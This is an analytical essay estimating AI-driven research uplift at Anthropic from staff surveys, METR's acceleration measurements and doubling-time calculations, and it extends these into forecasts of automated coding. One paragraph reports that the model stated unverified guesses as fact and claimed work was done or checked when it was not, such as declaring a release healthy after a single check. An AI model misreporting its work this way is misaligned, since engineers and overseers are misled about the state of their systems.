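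Companies also run system card surveys when a model is new. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, employees claimed several times that it had independently made a major research contribution. Each time the company followed up, it found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

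Answers can also change when someone discusses them with the respondent. In the survey of 18 people, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance it could do so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had for the previous model, but it did not hold such conversations this time. It also does not say whether anyone questioned the people whose answers produced the 4x figure. Redwood Research believed that reasonably informed employees who had thought about the issue in some detail would put serial uplift closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

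People may also count work as finished before they discover the errors in it. Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5 and found 41 in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and 16 in which it reported work as done or checked when it was not. In one case it told an engineer that a software release was healthy after checking for only one type of error. An engineer surveyed that afternoon might have counted the monitoring as time saved, then spent hours on the resulting incident.

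METR (2026) raised similar concerns when it reviewed the survey of model use in Anthropic's February risk report. It criticised the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and how Anthropic had framed them, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

### An employer's mixed interests

A company that sells coding assistants benefits when its staff report large gains, but Anthropic also has reasons to report small ones. Its safety policy sets a threshold at "dramatic acceleration", which means roughly that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. If the company crossed that threshold, it would have to treat the risks of automated research as present. It also prefers not to tell competitors what works.

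According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

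These figures describe research progress, while the 4x describes staff productivity. In April, Anthropic used this distinction to explain why a large multiple for staff productivity did not put it over the threshold, so it had less reason to play down the staff figure than the research figure.

### Why the surveys are still useful

Mythos Preview was not publicly available when Anthropic published the 4x figure, so outsiders could not run their own trial with it. Redwood Research called the survey approximately the only direct public evidence of how much the model sped people up. Redwood was unhappy with the survey but wanted better ones, preferably run by a third party. It would give most weight to answers from employees who understand the different kinds of uplift and are interested in forecasting, even if they are not a representative sample.

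Output records also support the direction of the trend. When Anthropic's engineers adopted Claude Code, merged pull requests per engineer rose by 67%, roughly in line with the 50% gain that staff reported in August 2025. The later eightfold rise in code also supports it, though not all of that rise is a gain in productivity.

Changes in who works at the company cannot explain all of this. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Some of the increase may not come from the tools, since people may adopt a tool when they have more to do. The study also found a limit on further gains. By August 2026, AI agents working interactively with staff ran for six hours for every hour an employee worked, and even non-technical employees would have needed half their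 week to read everything their agents produced.

Anthropic also argued in 2025 that the slowdown METR measured might not apply to its staff, because they avoid giving Claude the kinds of work that caused it. One engineer would not use Claude for a task of less than ten minutes. Another did tasks by hand when explaining the team's code to Claude would take too long. Choosing tasks well raises the real productivity gain, but people could still overestimate the gain on the tasks they choose.

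The surveys are therefore better evidence that uplift at Anthropic has grown a lot since 2024 than of how large it was on any given date.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

For METR's November 2026 assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, so the assessment drew on much more than staff opinion. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

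The main public measurement is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the single score that combines many benchmarks. It works as follows:

1. A statistical model places AI models and benchmarks on one scale, so that a model gets a higher score for doing well on harder benchmarks. In April the calculation used about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks.
2. Analysts keep only the models that set a new record for Anthropic, and plot their scores against time.
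3. They fit one straight line to the earlier records and another to the later ones.
4. They divide the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one.

METR found that scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Reasonable changes to the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged the ratio to be about 2 for well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

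Slopes are hard to measure with so few models and such noisy scores. Opus 5 scored 162.1, with an interval from 158.0 to 167.3. The scale fixes Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, at 130, so the average gain over the following 25 months was about 15 points a year. At that rate, the interval for Opus 5 covers about seven months of progress. The dividing date also matters. In April, Anthropic used the same method and calculated ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three models marked the change.

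A single large improvement can also look like faster growth. Mowshowitz points out that results from the public models alone are consistent with one jump at Mythos Preview and no change in the rate of progress. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x and made a one-time jump less plausible.

The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make comparisons with those companies' models misleading.

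METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025. The role of other factors fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. After interviewing the people involved, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without much help from AI.

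Anthropic redacted most of the reasons for the 80%, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the important evidence it had to leave out. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not settle the question.

### From research pace to labour uplift

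METR's 1.9x compares how quickly Anthropic's models improved in two periods. It does not compare the same staff with and without AI, so it could also reflect hiring, more chips for experiments or a good human idea rather than uplift from AI. Conversely, a shortage of computing power can hide a large labour uplift.

A model's effect on research progress also appears with a delay. Anthropic argued in April that progress up to the release of Mythos Preview reflected help from earlier models, so it was little evidence of Mythos Preview's own effect. Redwood Research accepted the delay but thought Anthropic had drawn the wrong conclusion, because if weaker models had sped up research considerably, stronger ones should speed it up more.

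Redwood Research's formula allows a rough conversion from overall progress to labour uplift. When compute stays the same, overall progress is ⅔ × labour^0.55 + ⅓. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9x acceleration, it contributes 0.72 of the additional 0.9, so AI alone makes progress 1.72 times as fast. The formula then gives a labour uplift of 3.8x. The next table repeats the calculation for METR's other results.

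| Measured acceleration | Acceleration due to AI | Implied labour uplift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1x (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.08x | 1.2x |
| 1.4x (all developers' models) | 1.32x | 2.0x |
| 1.5x (bottom of the interval) | 1.40x | 2.4x |
| 1.9x (central estimate) | 1.72x | 3.8x |
| 2.8x (top of the interval) | 2.44x | 8.1x |
| 2.9x (highest alternative analysis) | 2.52x | 8.7x |

Other assumptions change the estimate just as much. If AI accounts for half of the acceleration instead of 80%, the central estimate falls from 3.8x to 2.6x. With Redwood Research's alternative labour exponents, it becomes 2.8x (for an exponent of 0.7) or 11x (for 0.3).

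Cotra's higher estimate of labour uplift is 4x to 9x, and perhaps 10x by now. It starts from a full doubling of progress due to AI, which would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the labour uplift is the square of that speed-up. Cotra notes that 10x is surprisingly close to the 12x that staff report informally.

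That agreement only weakly supports the 12x figure, since the table's central estimate is less than a third of that and its whole range lies below 12x. The two kinds of evidence also may not be independent, because METR's data included surveys of Anthropic's employees. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't tell how much METR's estimate of AI's share relies on those surveys.

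## Estimating a doubling time from a few survey figures

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project calculated their doubling time from two of Anthropic's staff surveys. In September 2025, heavy users of Claude Code reported a median uplift of 1.25x with Sonnet 4.5. In April 2026, technical staff reported a geometric mean of about 4x with Mythos Preview. Lifland and colleagues concluded that excess uplift (the amount above 1x) was doubling about every two months, then adjusted the figure to about three and a half months. Reasonable changes to the inputs can make the estimate several times larger or smaller.

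### The two-point formula

If excess uplift grows exponentially from e₁ to e₂ in *T* months, then

doubling time = T / log₂(e₂/e₁)

For the two surveys:

1. Subtracting 1 from 1.25x and 4x gives excess uplifts of 0.25 and 3.
2. The second is 12 times the first.
3. A 12-fold rise is log₂ 12, or about 3.6 doublings.
4. Seven months divided by 3.6 doublings is about 2.0 months per doubling.

The formula gives a different answer if something other than excess uplift grows exponentially. Uplift itself rose 3.2-fold, or 1.7 doublings, which gives a doubling time of 4.2 months. The logarithm of uplift rose 6.2-fold, which gives a doubling time of 2.7 months. If the logarithm grows exponentially, uplift would square every 2.7 months, going from 1.25x to about 1.6x, then 2.4x, then 6x.

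The estimate also depends on which dates are used. Sonnet 4.5 came out on September 29 and Mythos Preview on April 7, so the interval is 6.2 months rather than seven, which shortens the doubling time of excess uplift to 1.7 months. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before the public announcement, and the AI Futures Project dates its internal deployment to February 24. Ending the interval on that date shortens it to 4.9 months and the doubling time to 1.4 months. A fair comparison would also start the interval when staff first had Sonnet 4.5, which would lengthen it again.

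### Dating a model by its capability

Lifland and colleagues did not use the two-month figure, because Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its release date. If one exceptional model produced much of the rise in uplift, a forecaster who extends the two-month trend assumes that equally exceptional models will keep arriving.

They corrected for this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They found the date at which the long-term trend in Anthropic's scores would reach Mythos Preview's score, and used that date instead of the release date. This gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. With 3.6 doublings, that implies an interval of about 12.5 months, so the correction moves Mythos Preview's date from April to around October 2026. The trend rose about 15 points a year, so this six-month shift would put the model about 7 points above the trend.

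The correction amounts to splitting the doubling time into two parts:

doubling time = index points per doubling of excess uplift ÷ index points gained per month

At 15 points a year, 12.5 months adds about 16 points. Excess uplift therefore doubled once for every 4.4 points, which takes 3.5 months at 1.25 points a month. Measuring the doubling in points suits the AI Futures Project's full model, which predicts uplift from capability and simulates capability growth separately.

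The weak point is the assumed pace of 15 points a year. METR later found that Anthropic's scores had been rising almost twice as fast since October 2025. METR's chart, reproduced by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), shows the annual gain rising from about 15 points to about 29. At 29 points a year, 4.4 points take 1.8 months, and the correction disappears. The choice between 3.5 months and 1.8 depends on whether Mythos Preview was a one-off jump or part of a faster trend. The scores of Anthropic's internal models are evidence for a faster trend, as Mowshowitz argues.

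Noise in the index adds uncertainty. The interval for Opus 5's score covered about seven months of progress at the old pace. If Mythos Preview's score is equally uncertain, its date on the trend could be almost four months earlier or later, and the corrected doubling time could be anywhere from 2.5 to 4.5 months, even if both survey figures are exact.

### How errors in the surveys carry through

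When uplift is close to 1x, a small error in it is a large error in excess uplift. For small errors,

error in ln(excess uplift) ≈ error in uplift ÷ excess uplift

If a survey is off by 0.1, so that it records 1.35x instead of 1.25x, the logarithm of excess uplift is off by about 0.4. The same error at 4x changes the logarithm by only 0.03. The relative error in the doubling time is approximately

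√[(σ₁/e₁)² + (σ₂/e₂)²] / ln(e₂/e₁)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard errors of the two uplift figures. If both are 0.1, the doubling time has a standard error of 16%, and the starting value accounts for more than 99% of the variance. If each is 10% of the uplift it belongs to, the standard error is 21%, and the starting value still accounts for 93% of the variance.

In the next table, the final uplift stays at 4x and only the starting value changes. The last column uses the corrected interval of 12.5 months.

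| Uplift in September 2025 | Rise in excess uplift | Doubling time over 7 months | Doubling time with the correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.05x | 60-fold | 1.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 1.1x | 30-fold | 1.4 months | 2.6 months |
| 1.25x | 12-fold | 2.0 months | 3.5 months |
| 1.5x | 6-fold | 2.7 months | 4.9 months |
| 2x | 3-fold | 4.4 months | 7.9 months |

A starting value of 1.5x is quite plausible, since Anthropic's survey of 132 staff gave that average one month earlier. Changing the final uplift from 4x to 3x or 5x would only move the uncorrected doubling time to 2.3 or 1.8 months.

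The survey about Opus 4.6 gives some idea of the sampling error. Its 16 respondents had a median excess uplift of 1 and a mean of about 1.5. If the answers follow a log-normal distribution, those figures imply a standard error of about a factor of 1.3 for the median. People may also misjudge their own uplift, and the surveys asked different groups, so a standard error of a factor of two for each excess-uplift figure seems reasonable. The true uplift would then have about a two-thirds chance of being between about 1.13x and 1.5x in September, and the same chance of being between 2.5x and 7x in April.

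Each figure has a standard error of a factor of two, or one doubling. The difference between two such figures therefore has a standard error of √2, or about 1.4, doublings, which makes the 95% range 3.6 ± 2.8 doublings. Dividing seven months by each end of that range gives a doubling time between 1.1 and 8.6 months.

| Standard error of each excess-uplift figure | Doublings in 7 months, 95% range | Doubling time, 95% range |
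| --- | --- | --- |
| Factor of 1.3 (sampling error only) | 2.4 to 4.7 | 1.5 to 2.9 months |
| Factor of 1.5 | 2.0 to 5.2 | 1.3 to 3.6 months |
| Factor of 2 | 0.8 to 6.4 | 1.1 to 8.6 months |
| Factor of 3 | −0.8 to 8.0 | 0.9 months to no growth at all |

With the corrected interval, a factor of two gives a range of 2.0 to 15 months. These ranges are lopsided because the number of doublings is in the denominator, so the doubling time goes to infinity as that number approaches zero. Doublings per month would be a better quantity to report and average, because its errors are roughly symmetrical and a value of zero means no growth.

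### When the measured effect is a slowdown

The formula takes the logarithm of the excess uplift (the uplift minus 1), so it fails if either study measures an uplift of 1x or less. METR's first trial found 0.84x, an excess uplift of −0.16. The confidence intervals from the second trial by Becker and colleagues also extend below 1x.

Leaving out studies that find a slowdown biases the estimate. Suppose the true uplift is 1.1x and many studies measure it, each with a standard error of 0.1. About one study in six will find a slowdown. If an analyst discards those, the remaining studies will have an average excess uplift of 0.13 instead of 0.10. Using 0.13 as the starting value would make later growth look slower than it was.

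A better approach is to fit the curve to uplift itself:

uplift = 1 + e₀ × 2^(t/D)

Here e₀ is the excess uplift at the start, *t* is the time since then and *D* is the doubling time. The fitted curve stays above 1x, but individual measurements can fall below it by chance. A result of 0.84x is therefore evidence that e₀ was small, but we can't tell from it how small, so it sets no lower limit on the doubling time. For example, if uplift rose to 2x in the year from early 2025, excess uplift doubled 6.6 times if uplift started at 1.01x and ten times if it started at 1.001x. For a group that AI really did slow down, we would first need to find when AI began to help, because a doubling time only makes sense after that.

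### Biases that cancel and biases that don't

Lifland and colleagues accept that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that excess uplift has still doubled more than three times in less than a year unless the bias has grown significantly. This is correct if employees inflate excess uplift by a constant factor, because the factor appears in both e₁ and e₂ and cancels. Other kinds of bias do not cancel, even when they stay constant. The next table shows what the true figures would be under different kinds of bias if employees reported 1.25x and 4x.

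| What employees did | True uplift, September | True uplift, April | True doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answered correctly | 1.25x | 4x | 2.0 months |
| Doubled their excess uplift both times | 1.13x | 2.5x | 2.0 months |
| Added 0.2 to their uplift both times | 1.05x | 3.8x | 1.2 months |
| Multiplied their uplift by 1.2 both times | 1.04x | 3.3x | 1.2 months |
| Multiplied their uplift by 1.5 both times | 0.83x | 2.7x | none |
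| Doubled their excess uplift in April only | 1.25x | 2.5x | 2.7 months |

If Anthropic's staff overestimated their uplift 1.5-fold both times, as the developers in METR's first trial did, AI was slowing them down in September, and excess uplift has no doubling time over this period. If they exaggerated by a smaller constant factor, such as a fifth both times, the true doubling time is shorter than the reported one, because the true starting value is even closer to 1x.

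A critic who argues for a longer doubling time must assume that staff inflated their estimates more as time went on. For the true doubling time to be 5 months rather than the corrected 3.5, staff must have inflated their excess uplift 2.1 times as much in April as in September. For it to be 7 months, they must have inflated it 3.5 times as much.

Growth of that size is possible. If Redwood Research's guess of about 1.5x for Mythos Preview is right, staff overstated their excess uplift sixfold. Excess uplift would then have doubled only once in seven months if the September figure was accurate, but the doubling time would still be two months if staff had overstated that figure sixfold too. Redwood Research's estimate covers only one date, so it can't settle which is right.

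Task substitution is one likely source of a growing bias. In METR's example of an engineer who splits the day between documents and pull requests, new-task uplift rises faster than value uplift as AI improves. If Anthropic's staff were in that engineer's position and reported new-task uplift, answers of 1.25x and 4x would correspond to value uplifts of 1.22x and 2.6x. Excess value would then double every 2.4 months instead of every 2.0, or every 4.4 months with the correction. That change is modest, but substitution could have a larger effect if staff spent much of their time on Cadillac tasks.

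Changes in the sample don't cancel either. The September survey drew its respondents from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, while the April figure came from technical staff in general. If heavy users have twice the excess uplift of their colleagues, a broader survey in September would have found about 1.13x and the doubling time would be 1.5 months, so the mismatch would make growth look slower than it was.

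Comparing a median from one survey with a mean from another can show growth that never happened. Opus 4.5's survey had a median of 2x and a mean above 3x, or excess uplifts of 1 and more than 2, so comparing its median with the mean of an identical survey would show at least one doubling. The actual comparison is between a median and a geometric mean, and that difference probably matters little. If the answers about Mythos Preview were as widely spread as those about Opus 4.6, a geometric mean of 4x would correspond to a median of about 3.7x, and the doubling time would still be 2.0 months.

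### Fitting four surveys

Anthropic also published medians for two models released between Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview. With all four figures, an analyst can fit a straight line to the base-2 logarithm of excess uplift by least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total squared distance from the points. The slope is the number of doublings per month.

| Model | Months after Sonnet 4.5 | Reported uplift | log₂ of excess uplift | Uplift on the fitted line |
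| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1.25x | −2 | 1.3x |
| Opus 4.5 | 1.8 | 2x | 0 | 1.6x |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.2 | 2x | 0 | 2.4x |
| Mythos Preview | 6.2 | 4x | 1.6 | 3.8x |

The slope is 0.50 doublings a month, which is a doubling time of 2.0 months, but the 95% interval for the slope runs from −0.11 to 1.11. At the top of that interval, excess uplift doubles every 0.9 months, and at the bottom it shrinks slowly. The 80% interval gives a doubling time between 1.3 and 4.3 months.

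Growth between consecutive surveys was uneven. Excess uplift quadrupled in the first 1.8 months, did not change in the next 2.4 months, and tripled in the last two months. Dropping Sonnet 4.5 from the fit lengthens the doubling time to 2.9 months, while dropping Opus 4.5 shortens it to 1.8 months.

The interval is wide mainly because there are so few points. Fitting a line means estimating two numbers, its slope and its height, so the degrees of freedom are the number of points minus two. With fewer degrees of freedom, the scatter around the line gives a less reliable estimate of the size of the errors, so the standard error of the slope must be multiplied by a larger number from the *t* distribution to get a 95% interval.

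| Surveys | Degrees of freedom | Multiplier for a 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | none exists |
| 3 | 1 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 8 | 2.3 |
| Very many | Very many | 1.96 |

A line always passes exactly through two points, leaving no scatter from which to estimate the error, which is why the earlier range of 1.1 to 8.6 months relied on an assumed error. Three points are barely better. Without Opus 4.5, a line explains 98% of the variation in the other three surveys, but the close fit could easily be luck, since the 95% interval for the slope still runs from −0.42 to 1.54 doublings a month.

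The usual formula also assumes that the surveys' errors are independent. Anthropic's respondents share an employer, and some may have answered more than one survey. The interval does not account for any bias the surveys share.

Adding surveys in the middle of the period does little to make the slope more precise. If every excess-uplift figure has the same error, the two middle surveys reduce the slope's standard error by only 7% compared with using just the first and last. Extending the period would help far more. METR's time horizons have a large advantage here because they span almost 12 doublings, from GPT-2's two seconds to o3's 110 minutes. An error of one doubling in the first or last figure would change a doubling time calculated from those two figures by less than a tenth. The same error would change it by more than a quarter for Anthropic's surveys, which span 3.6 doublings.

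Even benchmark trends can change quickly. METR (2026) reports that the trend in time horizons is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks, and it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the estimated doubling time for the length of cybersecurity tasks AI can complete fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two newer models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend, even though its tasks have answers that a computer can check.

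### What later figures add

The September and April surveys fit several kinds of curve equally well, but a later figure allows a rough test of whether growth is exponential. In November 2026, Cotra reported an informal staff figure of 12x, which is an excess uplift of 11, compared with 3 in April. The next table extends each curve from April to November.

| What grows steadily | Predicted uplift, November 2026 |
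| --- | --- |
| Uplift, by the same amount each month | 6.8x |
| Uplift, doubling every 4.2 months | 13x |
| Excess uplift, doubling every 2.0 months | 37x |
| Excess uplift, doubling every 3.5 months | 13x |
| The logarithm of uplift, doubling every 2.7 months | about 5,500x |

The reported 12x is close to the prediction that assumes uplift itself grows exponentially and to the one that uses the AI Futures Project's corrected doubling time for excess uplift. The two-month doubling time gives a prediction that is far too high, and the capability-based calculation is about as far off when it uses the faster pace that METR measured. Seven months at 29 points a year is 17 points, which at 4.4 points per doubling would mean an uplift of about 45x.

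This test is too weak to reject constant exponential growth with a doubling time between two and three and a half months, the range Lifland and colleagues considered. If excess uplift had grown at a constant rate from September to November of the next year, the September figure should have been about 1.8x instead of 1.25x, a gap of 1.7 doublings in excess uplift. But if all three figures have errors of a factor of two, the standard error of that gap is 2.4 doublings.

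Adding the 12x to the four-survey fit gives a doubling time of 2.6 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.6. The interval now excludes zero growth, mostly because the data cover twice as long a period. But the result depends heavily on one informal figure. If the true excess uplift in November was half as large, the doubling time becomes 3.3 months. The date is also a problem, because staff were describing unreleased models, while the other figures are dated by model release.

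Another late survey looks hard to reconcile with 12x. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 59% of Anthropic staff said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. The median among staff was therefore at least 4x. The question concerned tasks that AI is well suited to, where uplift should be higher than across a whole job. If staff had 12x overall, more than 59% should report at least 4x on these tasks. However, the 12x and 59% figures may describe different people and models. The 59% cannot be added to the series because it is the share of answers at or above a threshold, not an average.

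Surveys that asked the same people about two dates give much longer doubling times:

| Comparison | Uplift | Doubling time of excess uplift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 1.25x to 4x | 2.0 months, or 3.5 corrected |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview to November 2026 | 4x to 12x | 3.7 months |
| The same, from internal deployment | 4x to 12x | 4.5 months |
| Anthropic's 132 staff, August 2024 to August 2025 | 1.2x to 1.5x | 9.1 months |
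| METR's survey, March 2025 to March 2026 | 1.3x to 2x | 6.9 months |
| METR's survey, forecast to March 2027 | 2x to 2.5x | 20.5 months |

The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* describes the gain the 132 staff reported as a two- to threefold increase over the previous year. That is correct for excess uplift, which rose from 0.2 to 0.5, but uplift itself rose by only 25%, from 1.2 to 1.5.

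The starting values in these surveys come from memory, and a small error in them can change the result a lot. If people recall 1.2x when the truth was 1.1x, the estimated doubling time is much too long. Starting from 1.1x, the estimate for the 132 staff would be 5.2 months. Their answers also describe an earlier period than the system cards do, and excess uplift may have grown more slowly then. METR's survey overlaps in time with the system cards, but its questions were about the value of work instead of speed. A doubling time of seven months for technical workers in general is compatible with a shorter one at Anthropic, where staff get new models first.

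The forecast from METR's respondents implies that the doubling time will triple, from about seven months to more than 20, whereas exponential growth would keep it constant. They may have found it hard to imagine rapid growth, since a rise from 1.3x to 2x and then to 2.5x looks more like a straight line that is starting to flatten.

### How to get a better estimate

Asking a fixed panel the same question at regular intervals would remove the error from changing samples and cancel much of each respondent's bias. For example, someone who always reports twice their true excess uplift doesn't distort the measured growth rate. If a panel's errors in two surveys have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the change is less than half what it would be with two independent samples.

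Suppose the true doubling time is four months, and a forecaster wants to know the growth rate to within 25%. Two independent surveys, each with an error of a factor of two, would have to be 44 months apart. With the panel, 20 months would be enough. Both waits are long given how fast AI is improving, so reducing the error in each survey matters as much as repeating it.

Survey questions should specify the kind of uplift they mean and exclude task substitution. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR criticised the staff survey partly because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to questions like these. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey, whose results Anthropic only summarised. Publishing anonymised individual answers would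 help, because outsiders could then calculate the median, mean and geometric mean for each date and see how much the choice of average matters.

Experiments could replace some of the surveys. METR's fixed-task pilot assigned people different models in the same month, so its 1.8x does not depend on anyone's memory or on changes in staff. A larger version could include a group without AI and three or four models of different ages. That would show how many index points it takes to double excess uplift, a number the AI Futures Project currently infers from only two surveys. The models' release dates would then give the doubling time. Including tasks of several lengths would also help, since growth may be much faster on eight-hour tasks than on ten-minute ones.

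Until such data exist, any doubling time will depend partly on prior beliefs, which forecasters should state. Before seeing the surveys, a forecaster might have guessed a doubling time of six months, with an uncertainty of about a factor of 1.5. The corrected survey estimate of 3.5 months has a similar relative uncertainty if each excess-uplift figure is accurate to a factor of two. The two estimates therefore deserve about equal weight, and their geometric mean is 4.6 months. With the same data, a forecaster whose prior was three months would get 3.2 months.

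Kokotajlo did something like this informally. He chose a median of five months instead of 3.5, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who felt that the doubling time was longer. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen parameters that favored their existing views. They tried to set their parameters before looking at the resulting forecasts, though Lifland saw the simple model's results before setting his uplift parameters. Recording each prior and its weight before running the model would let readers separate what the surveys contributed from what the forecasters already believed.

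## Forecasts built on the doubling time

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project used its doubling time to predict when AI will reach Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose AI for coding. The simplest version of the forecast keeps the doubling time constant and needs three numbers, all of which depend partly on judgement.

### The three-parameter model

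Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were:

- **Uplift now: 2x.** Lifland and colleagues explain that he treated the 1.04x from METR's second trial as roughly a lower bound. He also considered Anthropic's 4x survey and a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole.
- **Doubling time of excess uplift: 5 months.** This is longer than the 3.5 months he got from Anthropic's surveys.
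- **Uplift at Automated Coder: 20x.** The project's full model gives 32x in the median case. The forecasters expect the true figure to be a little lower, because that model leaves out the option of having AI do coding tasks less efficiently than people would.

The time left is

months = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at Automated Coder − 1)/(uplift now − 1)]

1. Excess uplift is 1 now and must reach 19.
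2. A 19-fold rise is log₂ 19, or 4.25 doublings.
3. At five months each, 4.25 doublings take 21 months.
4. Counting from mid-August 2026, Automated Coder arrives in about May 2028.

The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Doublings left | Months | Automated Coder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
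| Doubling time of 9.5 months | 4.25 | 40 | Around the start of 2030 |
| Uplift now is 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally, while an error in either uplift figure only adds or removes a few doublings. For example, if current excess uplift is half of what Kokotajlo assumed, the date comes one doubling time (five months) later. A constant exaggeration by Anthropic's staff would therefore still shift the date, even though it cancels out of the doubling time.

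Errors in the parameters are likely to occur together. Someone who takes the surveys at face value would combine 4x with a doubling time of 3.5 months and expect Automated Coder in May 2027. A sceptic might combine 1.2x with 9.5 months and expect it in October 2031. Uncertainty about the doubling time alone can produce about as wide a range. If each survey's excess uplift is accurate only to a factor of two, the corrected doubling time could be from 2 to 15 months. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers, that gives dates from about May 2027 to December 2031.

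### How the full model differs

The full model calculates how much coding people and AI agents can do together at each level of AI capability. It then finds the level at which the AI alone would be worth more to a company than the engineers alone, so the forecaster doesn't need to choose a threshold such as 20x. The forecaster supplies today's uplift, its current doubling time and an assumption about how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty.

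The 105% ceiling on automation also makes uplift grow faster as it rises. Suppose *r* in the simplified formula, (1 + r)/(1 − 0.05r), grows exponentially, and excess uplift takes five months to double when uplift is 2x. The doubling time falls to 3.7 months at 10x and to less than three months at 20x. Uplift reaches 20x in February 2028 instead of May, and AI can do all the coding by late July.

The full model doesn't have capability growing at a constant rate either, because, like Kwa's, it includes the effects of automation, staffing and computing power on research. In August the forecasters also accounted for the time needed to train a new model before a better algorithm is useful, which mainly rules out some of the fastest scenarios after Automated Coder.

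With Kokotajlo's parameters, the full model's uplift-based median is October 2027, seven months earlier than the simple model's, according to figures that a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quoted from its website. The 10th and 90th percentiles are November 2026 and May 2031. Each forecaster then combined this method with two others and adjusted the result:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
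| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for a possible shortage of training data. He now thinks his instinct to do the same with the group's earlier model was right. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and cut it to 60%. He worried, among other things, that AI's judgement and trustworthiness might improve more slowly than its technical skill, and that this would slow uplift.

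### Uplift or time horizon?

As late as April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) considered METR's time horizon trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. To use it, they had to guess what horizon would be enough to automate coding. Kokotajlo had just cut his median for the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. He estimated at the time that horizons were doubling every four months, and at that rate the cut alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier.

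Kwa had objected in February to another parameter, which sets whether successive doublings of the horizon take more or less time. In METR's note on his simpler model, he pointed out that changing this parameter could move the forecast for Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspected that time horizon was too poorly defined to resolve the question, and that rough estimates of uplift could give "much tighter confidence intervals".

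Uplift is less sensitive to this because it needs fewer doublings. Going from 2x to 20x takes 4.25 doublings of excess uplift, while going from a horizon of one working week to one of 125 years takes 12.6 doublings (counting 2,000 working hours a year). The 125-year horizon was Lifland's median requirement when Kwa wrote. The next table starts with doubling times of five months for excess uplift and four months for horizons.

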